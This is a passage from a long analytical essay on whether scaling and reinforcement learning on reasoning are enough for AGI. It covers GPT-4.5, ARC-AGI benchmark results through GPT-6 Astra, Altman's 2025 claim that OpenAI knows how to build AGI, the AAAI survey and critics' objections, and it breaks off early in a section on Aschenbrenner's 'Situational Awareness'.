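In September 2024 OpenAI finished the first round of training on a large model it called Orion. Bloomberg reported in November that Orion had missed the company's targets, according to two people familiar with the model. It did badly on coding questions it hadn't trained on, and it was a smaller step up than GPT-4 had been from GPT-3.5. Google's next Gemini was also falling short of internal expectations, according to three people. Anthropic had found that Claude 3.5 Opus improved on its predecessor, but by less than its size and cost warranted. All the sources were anonymous. OpenAI and Anthropic declined to comment, and Google said it was pleased with its progress.

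Ilya Sutskever, one of the strongest believers in scale at the time of GPT-3, told Hu and Tong (2024), in *OpenAI and rivals seek new path to smarter AI*, that the gains from scaling up pretraining had plateaued. "Everyone is looking for the next thing," he said. He had a reason to say this, since he had left OpenAI to found a company working on an alternative, but it was still a large concession from someone with his record.

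OpenAI released Orion in February 2025 as GPT-4.5. *Introducing GPT‑4.5* (OpenAI, 2025) gives the model's scores alongside those of GPT-4o, OpenAI's previous general model, and o3-mini, a small reasoning model.

| Test (percent correct) | GPT-4o | GPT-4.5 | o3-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA (science) | 53.6 | 71.4 | 79.7 |
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 9.3 | 36.7 | 87.3 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing software) | 30.7 | 38.0 | 61.0 |
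| SWE-Lancer Diamond (freelance coding jobs) | 23.3 | 32.6 | 10.8 |
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 38.2 | 62.5 | 15.0 |

GPT-4.5 beat GPT-4o on every benchmark listed, so the larger training run had clearly improved the model. It also had much better factual knowledge than o3-mini, but the smaller o3-mini was far ahead on competition mathematics. Axios' *OpenAI debuts GPT-4.5, its biggest model yet* (2025) quotes a post in which OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, warned that GPT-4.5 "won't crush benchmarks".

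People who said that scaling had hit a wall could have meant that the loss had stopped falling, that the loss kept falling while abilities stood still, or that abilities kept improving but too slowly to justify the money. The public evidence on GPT-4.5 fits only the last of these. In The Decoder's *GPT 4.5 is "proof that we can continue the scaling paradigm"*, OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, explains that the company projects each model's performance from all its earlier ones, and that GPT-4.5 landed where the next order of magnitude should have put it. An outside calculation agrees with him. tmychow, in *Pre-training isn't dead, it’s just resting*, fitted a trend to eight Llama 3 models, which Meta had released within eight months and which ranged from 1 billion to 405 billion parameters. Extrapolated to ten times GPT-4's compute, the trend predicts scores no better than those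 GPT-4.5 actually got. (Using one company's models to predict another's is a rough method, but it should have exposed a collapse.)

GPT-4.5 was on trend but still uncompetitive. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that Josh You of the research group Epoch AI believes OpenAI considered it worse at coding than a smaller Claude model, which would have been "a big disaster" from the company's point of view. Each earlier GPT generation had used roughly 100 times the training compute of the one before, but GPT-5, which came out that summer, used less than GPT-4.5. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* attributes this to OpenAI's decision to concentrate on the training that follows pretraining, and predicts that compute would probably rise again with GPT-6.

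### Running out of the right data

The usual explanation for the shrinking gains was a shortage of text. Transformer estimates that GPT-5 would have needed 10²⁷ FLOP of pretraining to stay on the old trend. Under the Chinchilla rule of 20 tokens per parameter, a run that size needs about 58 trillion tokens, nearly four times what Meta reportedly used for Llama 3. Hu and Tong write that the models had already used up all the easily accessible data. Models can generate more text, but Lila Tretikov, an investor and former Microsoft executive, told Bloomberg that it was hard to make such data varied and good enough without human guidance.

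In an August 2026 essay, the AI researcher Beren Millidge gave a different explanation, based more on the kind of text than the amount. He compares a model to a telescope. More parameters are a wider aperture, longer training is a longer exposure, and both let the model resolve fainter patterns in its data. The patterns that matter for advanced mathematics are very faint on the open web, which has far more gossip and forum chatter than mathematics. While a model is weak, any improvement at predicting web text helps it with everything. Later, most of its extra capacity goes to things nobody wanted, and its loss can keep falling while its mathematics barely improves. Selecting better text makes the wanted patterns easier to detect, so a much smaller model can learn them. This would explain how a smaller Claude could beat GPT-4.5 at coding. The Decoder also suspects the training data, because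 GPT-4.5's knowledge stopped in October 2023 and methods for making synthetic data had improved since.

Millidge goes on to list what has to be in place before scaling works at all:

1. The training objective must keep rewarding a better understanding of the data, with no shortcut. Predicting the next token qualifies. Sorting pictures into categories doesn't, because a network can do it well while ignoring most of what is in them.
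2. The data must contain learnable patterns at every level of difficulty, so that there is always something more to learn.
3. The network must be able to represent those patterns, and the signals passing through it must neither explode nor fade as it grows.
4. The optimiser must stay stable over a long run.
5. The hardware and software must work at the intended size.

When one of these conditions isn't met, a bigger run helps little or not at all. Millidge thinks this is why the field took so long to discover scaling, since researchers who only enlarged an older network usually saw no benefit. Each condition also becomes harder to meet as runs grow. For example, a programming error may leak some information about the token the network is supposed to predict. A small network can't use the leak, so nobody notices the error until a large network learns to rely on it and the run collapses.

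He says much of this is a practitioner's tacit knowledge, and he doesn't test it. But it makes the strict version of the claim look fragile, because that version keeps the design and the objective fixed and so has no remedy when a condition stops holding at a larger size. In 2024 the condition on data was the one under strain, and the laboratories responded by changing both the data and the objective.

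### How a model learns to reason

OpenAI previewed o1, its first reasoning model, in September 2024. The company has published few details of its method, but the basic procedure is widely known.

To train a reasoning model, a developer starts with a pretrained model and a large set of problems whose answers a program can check. The model writes several attempts at each problem, working through intermediate steps before answering. The attempts differ because the model chooses each token partly at random. The program marks each attempt right or wrong. The training software then adjusts the model's parameters to make the tokens in successful attempts more likely and those in failed attempts less likely, and the process repeats with new problems.

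One common scheme weights each attempt in this adjustment by its mark minus the average mark for the problem. If the model gets 4 of 16 attempts right, the average is 0.25, so each correct attempt has a weight of +0.75 and each wrong one −0.25. If all 16 fail, the average is 0, so every weight is 0 and the model learns nothing from the problem. Pretraining is therefore still necessary, because a model has to be good enough to succeed sometimes before reinforcement learning can improve it. Chen similarly says that a model can't "just learn reasoning from scratch".

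The training makes habits like checking a result or abandoning a bad approach more common if they lead to more right answers, without anyone having to write out the correct line of reasoning. Hu and Tong report, though, that OpenAI also used data and feedback from people with PhDs and from industry experts for o1.

A developer can also make a trained model more accurate by running it for longer. A transformer does a roughly fixed amount of calculation for each token, so a model that answers a hard problem immediately can do very little calculation first. Writing out intermediate results allows more calculation and lets the model build on earlier steps. Alternatively, the model can make many attempts and choose among them. If it solves a problem once in 20 tries on average and a program can identify a correct solution, 100 independent tries will include at least one success with probability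 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or 99.4 percent. Real attempts are not fully independent, because a model tends to repeat its mistakes, and for many tasks no program can identify a good answer.

Noam Brown, who worked on o1, reported that letting a poker program think for 20 seconds per hand improved it as much as making the model 100,000 times larger and training it 100,000 times longer. Poker has exact rules and a clear score, so it is close to the best case for this technique.

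### Ord's objection about cost

In October 2025 the philosopher Toby Ord argued that reinforcement learning was a poor substitute for pretraining. He relied mostly on OpenAI's charts for o1 and o3, which plot scores on the AIME, a mathematics exam, against compute. Running a model 100 times longer typically raised its score from about 20 percent to 80 percent. Getting the same improvement from reinforcement learning took about 10,000 times as much training. Ord combined this with earlier estimates of how running time trades off against pretraining, and concluded that an improvement equal to one GPT generation would require 100 times the pretraining, 1,000 times the running time or a million times the reinforcement learning.

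One reason may be how little information reinforcement learning provides. A model learns from every token of text in pretraining, but in reinforcement learning it may generate thousands of tokens and receive only a grade of right or wrong, which carries at most one bit of information. Ord estimates that reinforcement learning provides less than a ten-thousandth as much information per unit of compute as pretraining.

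Ord argued that scaling up reinforcement learning had added little to the total compute used in training only because it started from almost nothing. The first reasoning models used about 1 percent as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pretraining, so a tenfold increase raised the total by only 9 percent. Once the two are equal, the next tenfold increase multiplies the total by 5.5. In a chart from xAI, Grok 4 appeared to have reached that point in July 2025. Ord expected perhaps one more jump in reasoning ability from this training, and after that mostly gains from running models for longer, which customers pay for every time they use the model. He therefore expected slower progress from compute than many people did.

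His measurements may well be right, but they come from a handful of charts, mainly of results on one mathematics exam, and some of the charts have the numbers removed from the compute axis. The laboratories don't publish how much compute they use for reinforcement learning, and Millidge wrote ten months later that there was still no widely accepted public scaling law for reinforcement learning.

The expectation of slower progress looks wrong so far. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, outperformed the eight-week-old GPT-5.6 by so much on the newest ARC test that the organisation behind the test called it a step change. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* credits "big bets across pre-training, reinforcement learning, and alignment", without giving the share of each. Ord's exchange rates could still be right, since they describe the gains from more compute when the method stays the same,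 and the methods and data kept changing. But they were a poor guide to the pace of the field. Longer reasoning also doesn't always cost more. On the same ARC test, Astra's run cost $26,098 at the highest reasoning setting and $49,791 at the lowest, because a model that reasons longer before acting wastes fewer moves.

### What an ARC puzzle looks like

Chollet published the first ARC test, now called ARC-AGI-1, in 2019. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of small coloured grids, and one rule turns the first grid of each pair into the second. In one puzzle, the first grid contains green outlines, some closed and some open, and the rule is to fill the closed ones with yellow. The solver has to work out the rule, apply it to a new grid, and get every cell right.

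The rules depend only on what Chollet calls core knowledge, such as objects, counting and simple geometry, which people acquire very early in life, so language and factual knowledge don't help. Every puzzle has its own rule, and the puzzles used for scoring are hidden, so a model can't have seen the answers. The design reflects a definition of intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. Chollet argues that enough training data can produce skill at almost any fixed task, so a high score on a familiar task is weak evidence of intelligence. ARC Prize, the organisation he co-founded to run the tests, defines AGI as a system that can acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. This is stricter than RAND's economic definition.

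People find the puzzles easy. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that two people scored 97 and 98 percent on the hidden ARC-AGI-1 puzzles. ARC-AGI-2, which came out in 2025, is harder and often combines several rules in one puzzle. Each of its puzzles was solved by at least two untrained members of the public.

The table gives percentages and leaves out tests that had not yet appeared or that have no comparable score. ARC-AGI-3 has two columns because ARC Prize runs it with two kinds of supporting software.

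| Date | Model | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3, standard | ARC-AGI-3, adapted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | GPT-3 | 0 | | | |
| May 2024 | GPT-4o | 5 | | | |
| December 2024 | o3 (preview) | 75.7 to 87.5 | | | |
| May 2025 | o3 | | 3 | | |
| December 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | | 37.6 | | |
| March 2026 | Best at launch | | | under 1 | |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 | 97.5 | 92.5 | 7.8 | |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 98.5 | 95.0 | 62.7 | 99.9 |
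| November 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | 98.5 | 95.8 | | 100 |

The scores from July 2026 on are mostly from ARC Prize's *Results*.

Chollet's scepticism looked well founded until the end of 2024. Four years of larger models had moved the score from 0 to 5 percent. That year he made a remark that Afifi-Sabet (2026), in *Quote of the day by ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet*, later revived: "Openai basically set back progress to AGI by five to 10 years". His complaint was that the company had ended the open publication of frontier research and that language models had drawn attention away from everything else. (Several outlets repeated the remark in October 2026 without making its age clear; Voss (2026), in *Former OpenAI Researcher Pushes AGI Back to 2034*, dates it correctly.)

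Then a preview version of o3 scored 75.7 percent with 6 attempts per puzzle and 87.5 percent with 1,024, which halved the error rate but took about 170 times as much computation. OpenAI had trained the model on some of the public practice puzzles, which probably helped, but GPT-4o had scored only 5 percent, and practice alone was unlikely to explain so large a gain. Chollet acknowledged the result as a genuine advance.

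The advance was narrower than it looked. Five months later, Chollet and colleagues reported that the released o3, which differed somewhat from the preview, scored 3 percent on ARC-AGI-2. The new test used the same format, and people could still solve every puzzle. A person who had learned to solve such puzzles would have found the new set harder, but wouldn't have scored close to zero.

### From grids to games

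A model passed 90 percent on ARC-AGI-2 about 16 months after its release. By then ARC Prize had released a quite different test. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) describes a set of simple games that come without instructions. The player has to find out what the controls do, work out what counts as winning, and then plan how to win. One game is a maze with guards and moving patrols. People can solve all the games, but the best models scored under 1 percent at the launch in March 2026.

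The score also depends on how many actions a player takes. ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public and used the median number of actions per level as its human baseline. A program that tries everything until something works therefore scores badly even if it eventually wins.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra also nearly achieved a perfect score on that test, reaching 99.9 percent with the adapted software at its best reasoning setting. At the highest setting, it used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96 percent of levels. ARC Prize had expected this kind of efficiency to keep separating people from machines, and admits that it was wrong. Chollet had predicted in February that the test would last about a year, or less if laboratories targeted it directly. Pixel Magazine's *GPT-6 Astra baralha benchmarks, mas acelera previsão de AGI* (2026) reports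 that after Astra's result he judged progress to be twice as fast as he had forecast and brought forward his date for AGI.

The large difference between Astra's two scores comes from memory. In both setups, software shows the model the state of the game and carries out its moves. In the standard setup, the model keeps only its written notes from one turn to the next. The adapted setup also preserves its hidden reasoning and condenses long histories. These additions mattered more than the amount of reasoning. At the lowest reasoning setting, the model scored 35.2 percent in the standard setup and 96.7 percent in the adapted one.

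Critics objected when OpenAI promoted the higher, adapted score, and The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* treats the lower, standard score as the result the test supports. Chollet's rule is more lenient. In The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, he rejects software built for the test or containing knowledge about it, but accepts general settings that every customer can use. By that rule, the adapted score fairly represents what Astra can do, while the standard score is better for comparing companies. Even on the standard setup, the improvement since March is very large.

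Neither figure shows whether the models have acquired a general ability to learn. A laboratory can't train on the answers to hidden puzzles, but it can train on thousands of similar puzzles, and Chollet believes that laboratories did target ARC-AGI-2. Scores from the first weeks of an unfamiliar kind of test are therefore more informative than scores from a year later, and models started near zero on all three tests. Skill on the grid puzzles of ARC-AGI-2 has often failed to carry over to the games of ARC-AGI-3. In October 2026 DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash scored 78 percent on ARC-AGI-2 and 6 percent on ARC-AGI-3. GPT-5.6 showed a similar gap in July, though OpenAI later got a much better result from it with different settings.

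On the other hand, models are beating each new test sooner. The first lasted five years, the second 16 months and the third between five and six months. If laboratories were only training their models on each format, the change from still grids to interactive games should have slowed them down. It seems more likely that the models are getting better at learning and the laboratories are getting better at preparing them. ARC Prize is considering open-ended innovation and self-improving AI as subjects for its next test, and the first scores should help show how much of the progress comes from each cause.

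### Was scale enough?

The ARC-AGI-1 results count against the strict version of the claim. Between GPT-3 and GPT-4, pretraining compute grew about a hundredfold and the score rose by five points. Then OpenAI changed the training objective, and within seven months of GPT-4o's release the score was above 75. A defender can reply that the loss never left its trend and that a far larger pretrained model might have learned to solve the puzzles too. The defender may be right, but the companies with the most to gain from that experiment decided it wasn't worth the money, so the strict version can be defended only as a claim about training runs that nobody intends to fund.

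The broad version is harder to judge. Reinforcement learning is decades old, and the GPT-3 paper listed it as a likely addition to pure prediction, so believers in the broad version had named the method in advance. The memory that raised Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3 is plainly engineering. On this reading, the field already had everything essential in 2020 and needed only time and money to combine it.

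Others would say that the list named a whole field, reinforcement learning, but omitted the discovery that rewarding correct answers could produce long, self-correcting reasoning. Researchers had applied reinforcement learning to language models for years, mostly to make them more agreeable, before anyone showed this publicly. Sutskever described the period as a return to "the age of wonder and discovery". If reasoning models were a new idea, getting from GPT-3 to the current scores required at least one new idea, and anyone forecasting AGI from compute has to guess how many more it will take and when they will come.

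Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of pure scaling, sees symbolic models of the world as a second missing idea in the results. Astra solved the games by writing compact symbolic descriptions of them, recording where each control was and what it did, and then planning with those descriptions. Marcus (2026), in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, calls this "extraordinarily vindicating", because he has argued for nearly a decade that AI needs such models. The behaviour does resemble what he asked for, but it's unclear whether it supports his view of how to build AI, because OpenAI hasn't explained enough to tell whether it designed the behaviour or the model acquired it in training.

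It seems fairest to call reinforcement learning on reasoning a known method that worked much better than most people expected. On that reading, the broad version passes the ARC tests, though passing them is not AGI. ARC Prize itself declines to call Astra AGI because ARC's games are small and closed and follow fixed rules, unlike most of what people do. Marcus expects the models to remain strongest where a program can check the answer. None of the three tests measures whether a system can keep learning for months in a job, one of the abilities people doubted that known methods could supply.

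Reasoning models also make it harder to find out what a laboratory has built. A pretrained model that answers at once has much the same abilities whoever runs it, but a reasoning model's abilities depend on how long it runs and on the software around it, as Astra's scores of 35 and 97 percent at the same reasoning setting show. A laboratory that tests for a dangerous ability on a small budget, or with plain software, can therefore miss one that a customer with more money or better software will find.

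## OpenAI's 2025 statement that it knows how to build AGI

On January 5, 2025, about two weeks after the o3 preview's high score on ARC-AGI-1, Sam Altman published an essay, "Reflections", to mark ChatGPT's second anniversary. He wrote, "We are now confident we know how to build AGI as we have traditionally ..." He thought the first AI agents might "join the workforce" that year and materially change what companies produce. He also wrote that OpenAI was beginning to aim beyond AGI, at superintelligence.

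Altman gave no evidence for this. Most of the essay is about the company's history, and the passage on AGI describes no method, result or test. VentureBeat (2025) pointed out that he gave no date either. His confidence probably came from the reasoning models. Pachocki (2026), now OpenAI's chief scientist, recalls in *An Alien Mind* that the company got its first convincing results with them in mid-2023. He spent the night of those results at the office with a colleague, trying to take in that they would see machines "meaningfully smarter than ourselves" in their lifetimes. By the time of Altman's essay, OpenAI had had 18 months to see whether the method kept working.

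Altman's "We know how" means only that nothing essential remains to be discovered, which is the broad version of the claim. He did not write that scale was enough, and he could hardly have meant it, since OpenAI had just changed its training objective and was getting its best results from the change. Knowing how to build AGI is also easier if the definition is loose. VentureBeat gives OpenAI's definition as "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans", which does not specify which humans, at what tasks, or whether the system has to keep learning.

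Only the prediction about agents could be checked within the year. Fortune (2025) reported that Andrej Karpathy, who had helped lead OpenAI in its early years, dismissed agents' work as "slop" in October 2025. Two months later he called agents "alien tools" that were "rocking the profession", according to 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* So the prediction came roughly true for programmers, but only at the end of the year. Other work changed more slowly. *Sam Altman最新访谈* (2026), from the Chinese business site 虎嗅网, summarises an August 2026 interview in which Altman admitted that he had expected GPT-4 to upend the software industry quickly and had underestimated the inertia of companies and people. He said that he still copies and pastes between emails himself, even though he has OpenAI's coding agent, Codex.

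### Another transformer to find

In a talk in early 2026, Altman said he would bet there was "another new architecture to find" that would be "as big of a gain" as the transformer had been over the LSTM, the main network design for text before 2017. In *Sam Altman concedes that we need major breakthroughs beyond mere scaling*, Marcus calls this a "significant retrenchment" from the claim fourteen months earlier and a sign that insiders are losing faith in pure scaling.

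In the words Marcus quotes, Altman bets that a breakthrough exists and says he would look for it. That is different from conceding that a breakthrough is needed, which is how Marcus's headline presents the remark. Someone can know how to build AGI and still expect a much better method to be found. If a better architecture is found, AGI will come sooner, so the remark is no reason to expect a delay.

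Marcus does have a point about the size of the advance. The transformer improved on the LSTM in ability as well as efficiency. In their 2020 work on scaling laws, Kaplan and colleagues found that LSTMs predicted the first tokens of a passage about as well as transformers did but fell behind on later ones, because they made poor use of a long context. If the next architecture brings a gain of that kind, current models may lack some ability that they could acquire only with an impractical amount of compute. The remark is therefore hard to reconcile with the strict version of the claim, but it is compatible with the broad version, the only one Altman had made.

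OpenAI's later statements are good evidence that it had not changed its mind. Its president, Greg Brockman, told Big Technology in spring 2026 (*OpenAI President Greg Brockman*) that the debate about how far text models can go was over and that "it is going to go to AGI". In July, Altman judged AGI to be very close and GPT-5.6 to be near the threshold, according to 龙's *Altman复盘OpenAI最艰难一年*, a Chinese account of a podcast interview. Both men sell the product they were describing, so their confidence is weak evidence about AGI itself.

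A remark Altman made in October 2025 is harder to reconcile with the essay. The Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity* reports that he said OpenAI had an internal goal of building an automated AI researcher by March 2028, and added, "We may totally fail at this goal". Research is intellectual work, so an AGI ought to be able to do it. The two statements are consistent if Altman doubted only the deadline, but if he doubted that known methods could produce such a researcher, OpenAI was less confident than it had announced.

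### The AAAI survey

Two months after Altman's essay, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society, published a report that seemed to contradict him. AAAI (2025) asked 24 experienced researchers to write about the state of the field and surveyed its wider community on the same topics. Landymore reports in *Majority of AI Researchers Say Tech Industry Is Pouring Billions* that 76 percent of respondents thought "scaling up current AI approaches" was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to yield AGI.

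The survey had 475 respondents. About 20 percent were students, 67 percent gave a university as their main affiliation and 19 percent worked in corporate research. Just over half were in North America. Respondents chose which topics to answer questions on. Slightly over 55 percent chose reasoning, 31 percent chose robots and other embodied AI, and 36 percent chose public perceptions of AI, according to the chapter *AI Perception vs. Reality*. At those rates, 76 percent would be between 110 and 200 people. With 150 answers, the margin of error is about 7 percentage points, so chance alone would not change the result much. The larger worry is that people with strong opinions about AGI were probably the most likely to answer questions about it, and nobody knows whether that raised or lowered the figure.

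A more basic problem is that the phrase "current AI approaches" is ambiguous. TechSpot paraphrased the question as being about adding computing power and data to current models, which is the strict version of the claim, and The Decoder presented the result as scepticism about language models. But the phrase can also cover reinforcement learning, search, and every other method in use in early 2025. The 76 percent who answered "unlikely" must include some respondents who read the phrase narrowly and could have agreed with all of Altman's essay, and others who read it broadly and were contradicting him.

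The survey is good evidence that AI researchers, most of them academics, did not share the laboratories' confidence in early 2025. It is much weaker evidence about who was right, because university researchers had not seen the laboratories' unpublished results, though they also had no financial stake in the outcome. The majority's answer of "unlikely" did not commit them to a date or a score, so no result short of AGI can prove them wrong.

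In the same report, 61.8 percent of those who answered the question said that at least half of a system with human-level reasoning would have to consist of symbolic AI, meaning explicit rules and logic. The models that have since made the largest advances in reasoning are neural networks trained by reinforcement learning, which suggests that the estimate was too high. It may still be partly right, because these models write and run programs, and symbolic software checks their proofs. There is no agreed way to measure how much of the reasoning these symbolic parts account for.

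According to The Decoder, the panel found that current systems struggled with long-term planning, could not learn continuously, lacked episodic memory (memory of particular past events) and were weak at causal reasoning. Planning has improved the most. *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* (Williams, 2026) cites measurements by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, of the length, in hours of skilled human work, of the software tasks that models complete half the time. That length doubled about every seven months from 2019 and has doubled every three to four months since 2024, an 8- to 16-fold increase each year. Memory has improved through added software, as in the ARC-AGI-3 tests, and continual learning has improved least.

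Other forecasts from outside the laboratories have also been too low. Williams recalls a 2022 tournament in which superforecasters, people with proven records of prediction, gave an AI a 2.3 percent chance of winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. An AI did so in July 2025, four months after AAAI published its report.

Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who worked on the report, told New Scientist that the investment in scaling had always seemed misplaced because it came without a comparable effort to understand the systems. His objection would apply even if scaling worked, and would arguably be more pressing then.

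### What the dissenters think is missing

In a November 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, Ilya Sutskever said that models generalise dramatically worse than people. He compared current models to a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and memorises every technique, and said that a student who also does well after only 100 hours would have the better career. He did not believe that a hundredfold increase in scale would change this, and thought the field had to go back to research.

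At the end of 2026, support for this objection is mixed. On the ARC tests, models behaved like Sutskever's first student, though they caught up faster on each new test. In *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026), Beren Millidge said the most likely technical reason for having no superintelligence in 2036 would be a failure to generalise beyond what people put into benchmarks and training. He called that outcome unlikely, because reinforcement learning already produces some generalisation in practice.

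Yann LeCun's main argument is that text contains too little information for an AI to learn how the physical world works. He calculates that a four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours and that the eyes send the brain about 2 million bytes a second. That comes to about 10¹⁴ bytes, roughly as much as all the text a large language model is trained on. He thinks a system that learned from the physical world could predict the results of its actions and use those predictions to plan. The byte comparison is less persuasive than it looks, since most of what an eye sends is redundant and children born blind still grow up intelligent.

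LeCun's second argument was that errors accumulate. If each token has an independent chance *e* of being a mistake that ruins the answer, an answer of *n* tokens is right with probability (1 − *e*)ⁿ. If *e* is 0.001 and *n* is 10,000, that probability is about 1 in 22,000. But reasoning models routinely write correct answers of that length. The formula assumes that mistakes can't be repaired, whereas these models learned in training to notice mistakes and correct them.

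The physical half of the objection is stronger. In the July interview that 龙 describes, Altman estimated that robots were two to three years from being as widely useful as ChatGPT. He does not take this as a reason to doubt that AGI is close, which makes sense only if AGI is defined by work done at a computer.

**Learning on the job.** Richard Sutton's dissent is awkward for believers in scale because they revere his 2019 essay "The Bitter Lesson", which argued that general methods that exploit more computation eventually beat methods built on human knowledge. Fortune reports that by autumn 2025 he was calling language models a "dead end". He still believes in computation, but he objects to learning from human text and then stopping. "All learning is continual", he says in Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, where he puts language models at roughly a quarter of intelligence.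 He argues that the world is so much more complicated than any agent or simulator that whatever an agent has learned is an approximation it must keep correcting.

The obstacle is catastrophic forgetting, in which a network that trains on new material loses what it learned earlier. Sutton calls this "totally curable" with the ideas behind continual backprop, a training method he helped develop. It keeps resetting a few of the network's least useful units so that the network can keep learning. Sutton has founded a company, Oak Lab, to build agents this way, so he also has a commercial interest in the claim, and he has not yet shown that the approach works in a system that competes with the leading models.

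Dario Amodei, one of the believers, has suggested a simpler remedy, in which a model with a long enough context could carry its experience as text and never need to change its parameters. In late 2025 his Anthropic colleague Sholto Douglas predicted that continual learning would probably be solved in a satisfying way during 2026. Judging by what practitioners said in September, that has not happened yet. In *我们距离RSI还有多远？*, a Chinese report on the rest of Millidge's conversation with Patel, 张 writes that Charlie O'Neill of the model-training company Baseten said models begin to lose general abilities after a few hundred small updates. Reinforcement learning disturbs the parameters less, but for the same reason it adds little new knowledge. Developers get around the problem by replacing the model often. The coding company Cursor tests an updated version of its model every five hours and releases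 it only if it has improved. O'Neill and the other guests expect the gap between new models to shrink from months to weeks, then days, then hours, at which point they would count continual learning as solved. Sutton presumably would not, since each model would still learn during training and not while it is being used.

**Judgement.** John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI who led the work behind ChatGPT's training, is now chief scientist at Thinking Machines. He told Patel that people greet each new model as AGI and that it "starts to feel dumb after a month or so". In his view, models have worse judgement than people and don't check their own work well enough, so a researcher whose model writes far more code doesn't become 100 times more productive. Arithmetic supports his point about productivity. If a model does a share *p* of the work instantly and people do the rest at their old speed,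 the whole job gets done 1/(1 − *p*) times as fast. A model that does 80 percent of the work makes research five times as fast, and a tenfold gain requires 90 percent.

daily.dev's *ChatGPT co-inventor says chat models were never going to get us to* AGI, a summary of a thread by Schulman that contains none of his own words, makes him sound like an opponent of the whole approach. He isn't one. 张 reports that he expects AI to surpass the best human experts at all computer-based work within three to four years, and that all three guests found a tenfold gain in AI researchers' productivity within two years quite credible. Schulman thinks deciding what people actually want from a model will be the last part of the work left to humans. His objection concerns how many more rounds of improvement it will take.

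**Open-ended work.** Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, see a "growing chasm" between tasks whose results are easy to verify and tasks whose results are not. They had frontier agents carry out AI research and write it up, and expert reviewers "unambiguously" rejected the papers. Reinforcement learning would tend to produce such a gap, since no program can grade a research agenda or a business strategy.

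Progress on verifiable tasks has been extraordinary. Williams notes that a mathematician at Anthropic, working with Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026. The proof can be checked, but nobody could have told the model how to find it, so verifiable tasks are no longer just routine ones. On tasks that are harder to verify, 80,000 Hours' review cited evidence from the first half of 2026 that AI still struggled to run a business. METR found that Anthropic's models have been improving at nearly twice their earlier rate since October 2025, probably mostly because of AI's own contribution. This finding falls between the two, because AI is plainly helping with research, but METR measured the improvement on benchmarks, where answers can be checked. The rejected papers also came from agents older than GPT-6 Astra, and Kapoor and colleagues plan to repeat the trial with newer ones.

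Their objection applies most directly to the indirect version of the claim, in which AI finds whatever is missing. O'Neill distinguishes research towards a measurable goal from research whose goal nobody can specify in advance. His example of the second kind is OpenAI's decision to predict the next token of a large body of text while DeepMind was trying to solve intelligence through games. Adam Marblestone doubts that models will soon make such leaps.

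### What "already capable" can mean

People who say that a laboratory can already build AGI may mean that it knows all the methods required. Altman claimed this of OpenAI in 2025, and the two years since have supported him, as known methods kept producing abilities that sceptics had called missing. But if continual learning counts as part of AGI, and somebody still has to discover how to do it reliably, then OpenAI knew most of the required methods but not all of them.

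They may instead mean that OpenAI can pay to build it. Altman says that building computing capacity is fast becoming one of the most expensive infrastructure projects in history. He recalls that when OpenAI first approached suppliers, nearly all of them told him he was crazy. In early 2025, around the time he announced that the company knew how to build AGI, OpenAI was worried that its revenue would not keep up with the computing power it was buying, and it expanded into consumer and media products partly to make use of the chips. Revenue then grew faster than anyone had expected, and OpenAI dropped several of those products, including the video generator Sora. Recipes spread when researchers publish or change jobs, but only a few companies can raise this much money, which limits how many can join a race.

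Or they may mean that someone has already built AGI. In a February 2026 commentary in Nature, Eddy Chen, Mikhail Belkin and two colleagues argued that human-level machine intelligence had arrived. According to the summary in Duraisamy (2026), in *Artificial [jagged/operational] General Intelligence is here*, they require breadth and depth but not perfection, and point out that no individual human could pass a test that demanded every expert's skill at once. That rules out the most demanding definitions, but it doesn't answer Sutton's objection, because learning on the job isn't a rare expert skill, and almost any new employee is better at the work after a month.

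OpenAI came close to saying the same in September 2026. At the launch of GPT-6 Astra, Brockman told reporters it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era" (Siegler, 2026, *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*). Asked whether the company was formally declaring that it had built AGI, he called the term a "mission concept or spiritual concept" that no longer triggered anything in a contract. OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft had once depended on the term, so both companies had a reason to care what it meant. A company that promises to take some precaution before building AGI now has no agreed point by which it must do so, unless it supplies a definition that other people can check.

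## "Situational Awareness": turning scale into a date

In June 2024, seven months before Altman's essay, the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner published a series of essays called *SITUATIONAL AWARENESS*. Altman gave no date for AGI, but Aschenbrenner wrote that "AGI by 2027 is strikingly plausible". By AGI he meant an AI that could do all the work of an AI researcher or engineer, and almost any other job that people do remotely. He got the date by adding up growth rates, so anyone who doubts one can change it and redo the sum.

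### Counting orders of magnitude

Aschenbrenner makes this calculation in the opening chapter, *I. From GPT-4 to AGI*. He counts in effective compute, the physical compute in a training run multiplied by the efficiency of the training methods. A new method that reaches the same performance with a tenth of the compute adds one order of magnitude, just as ten times as many chips would.

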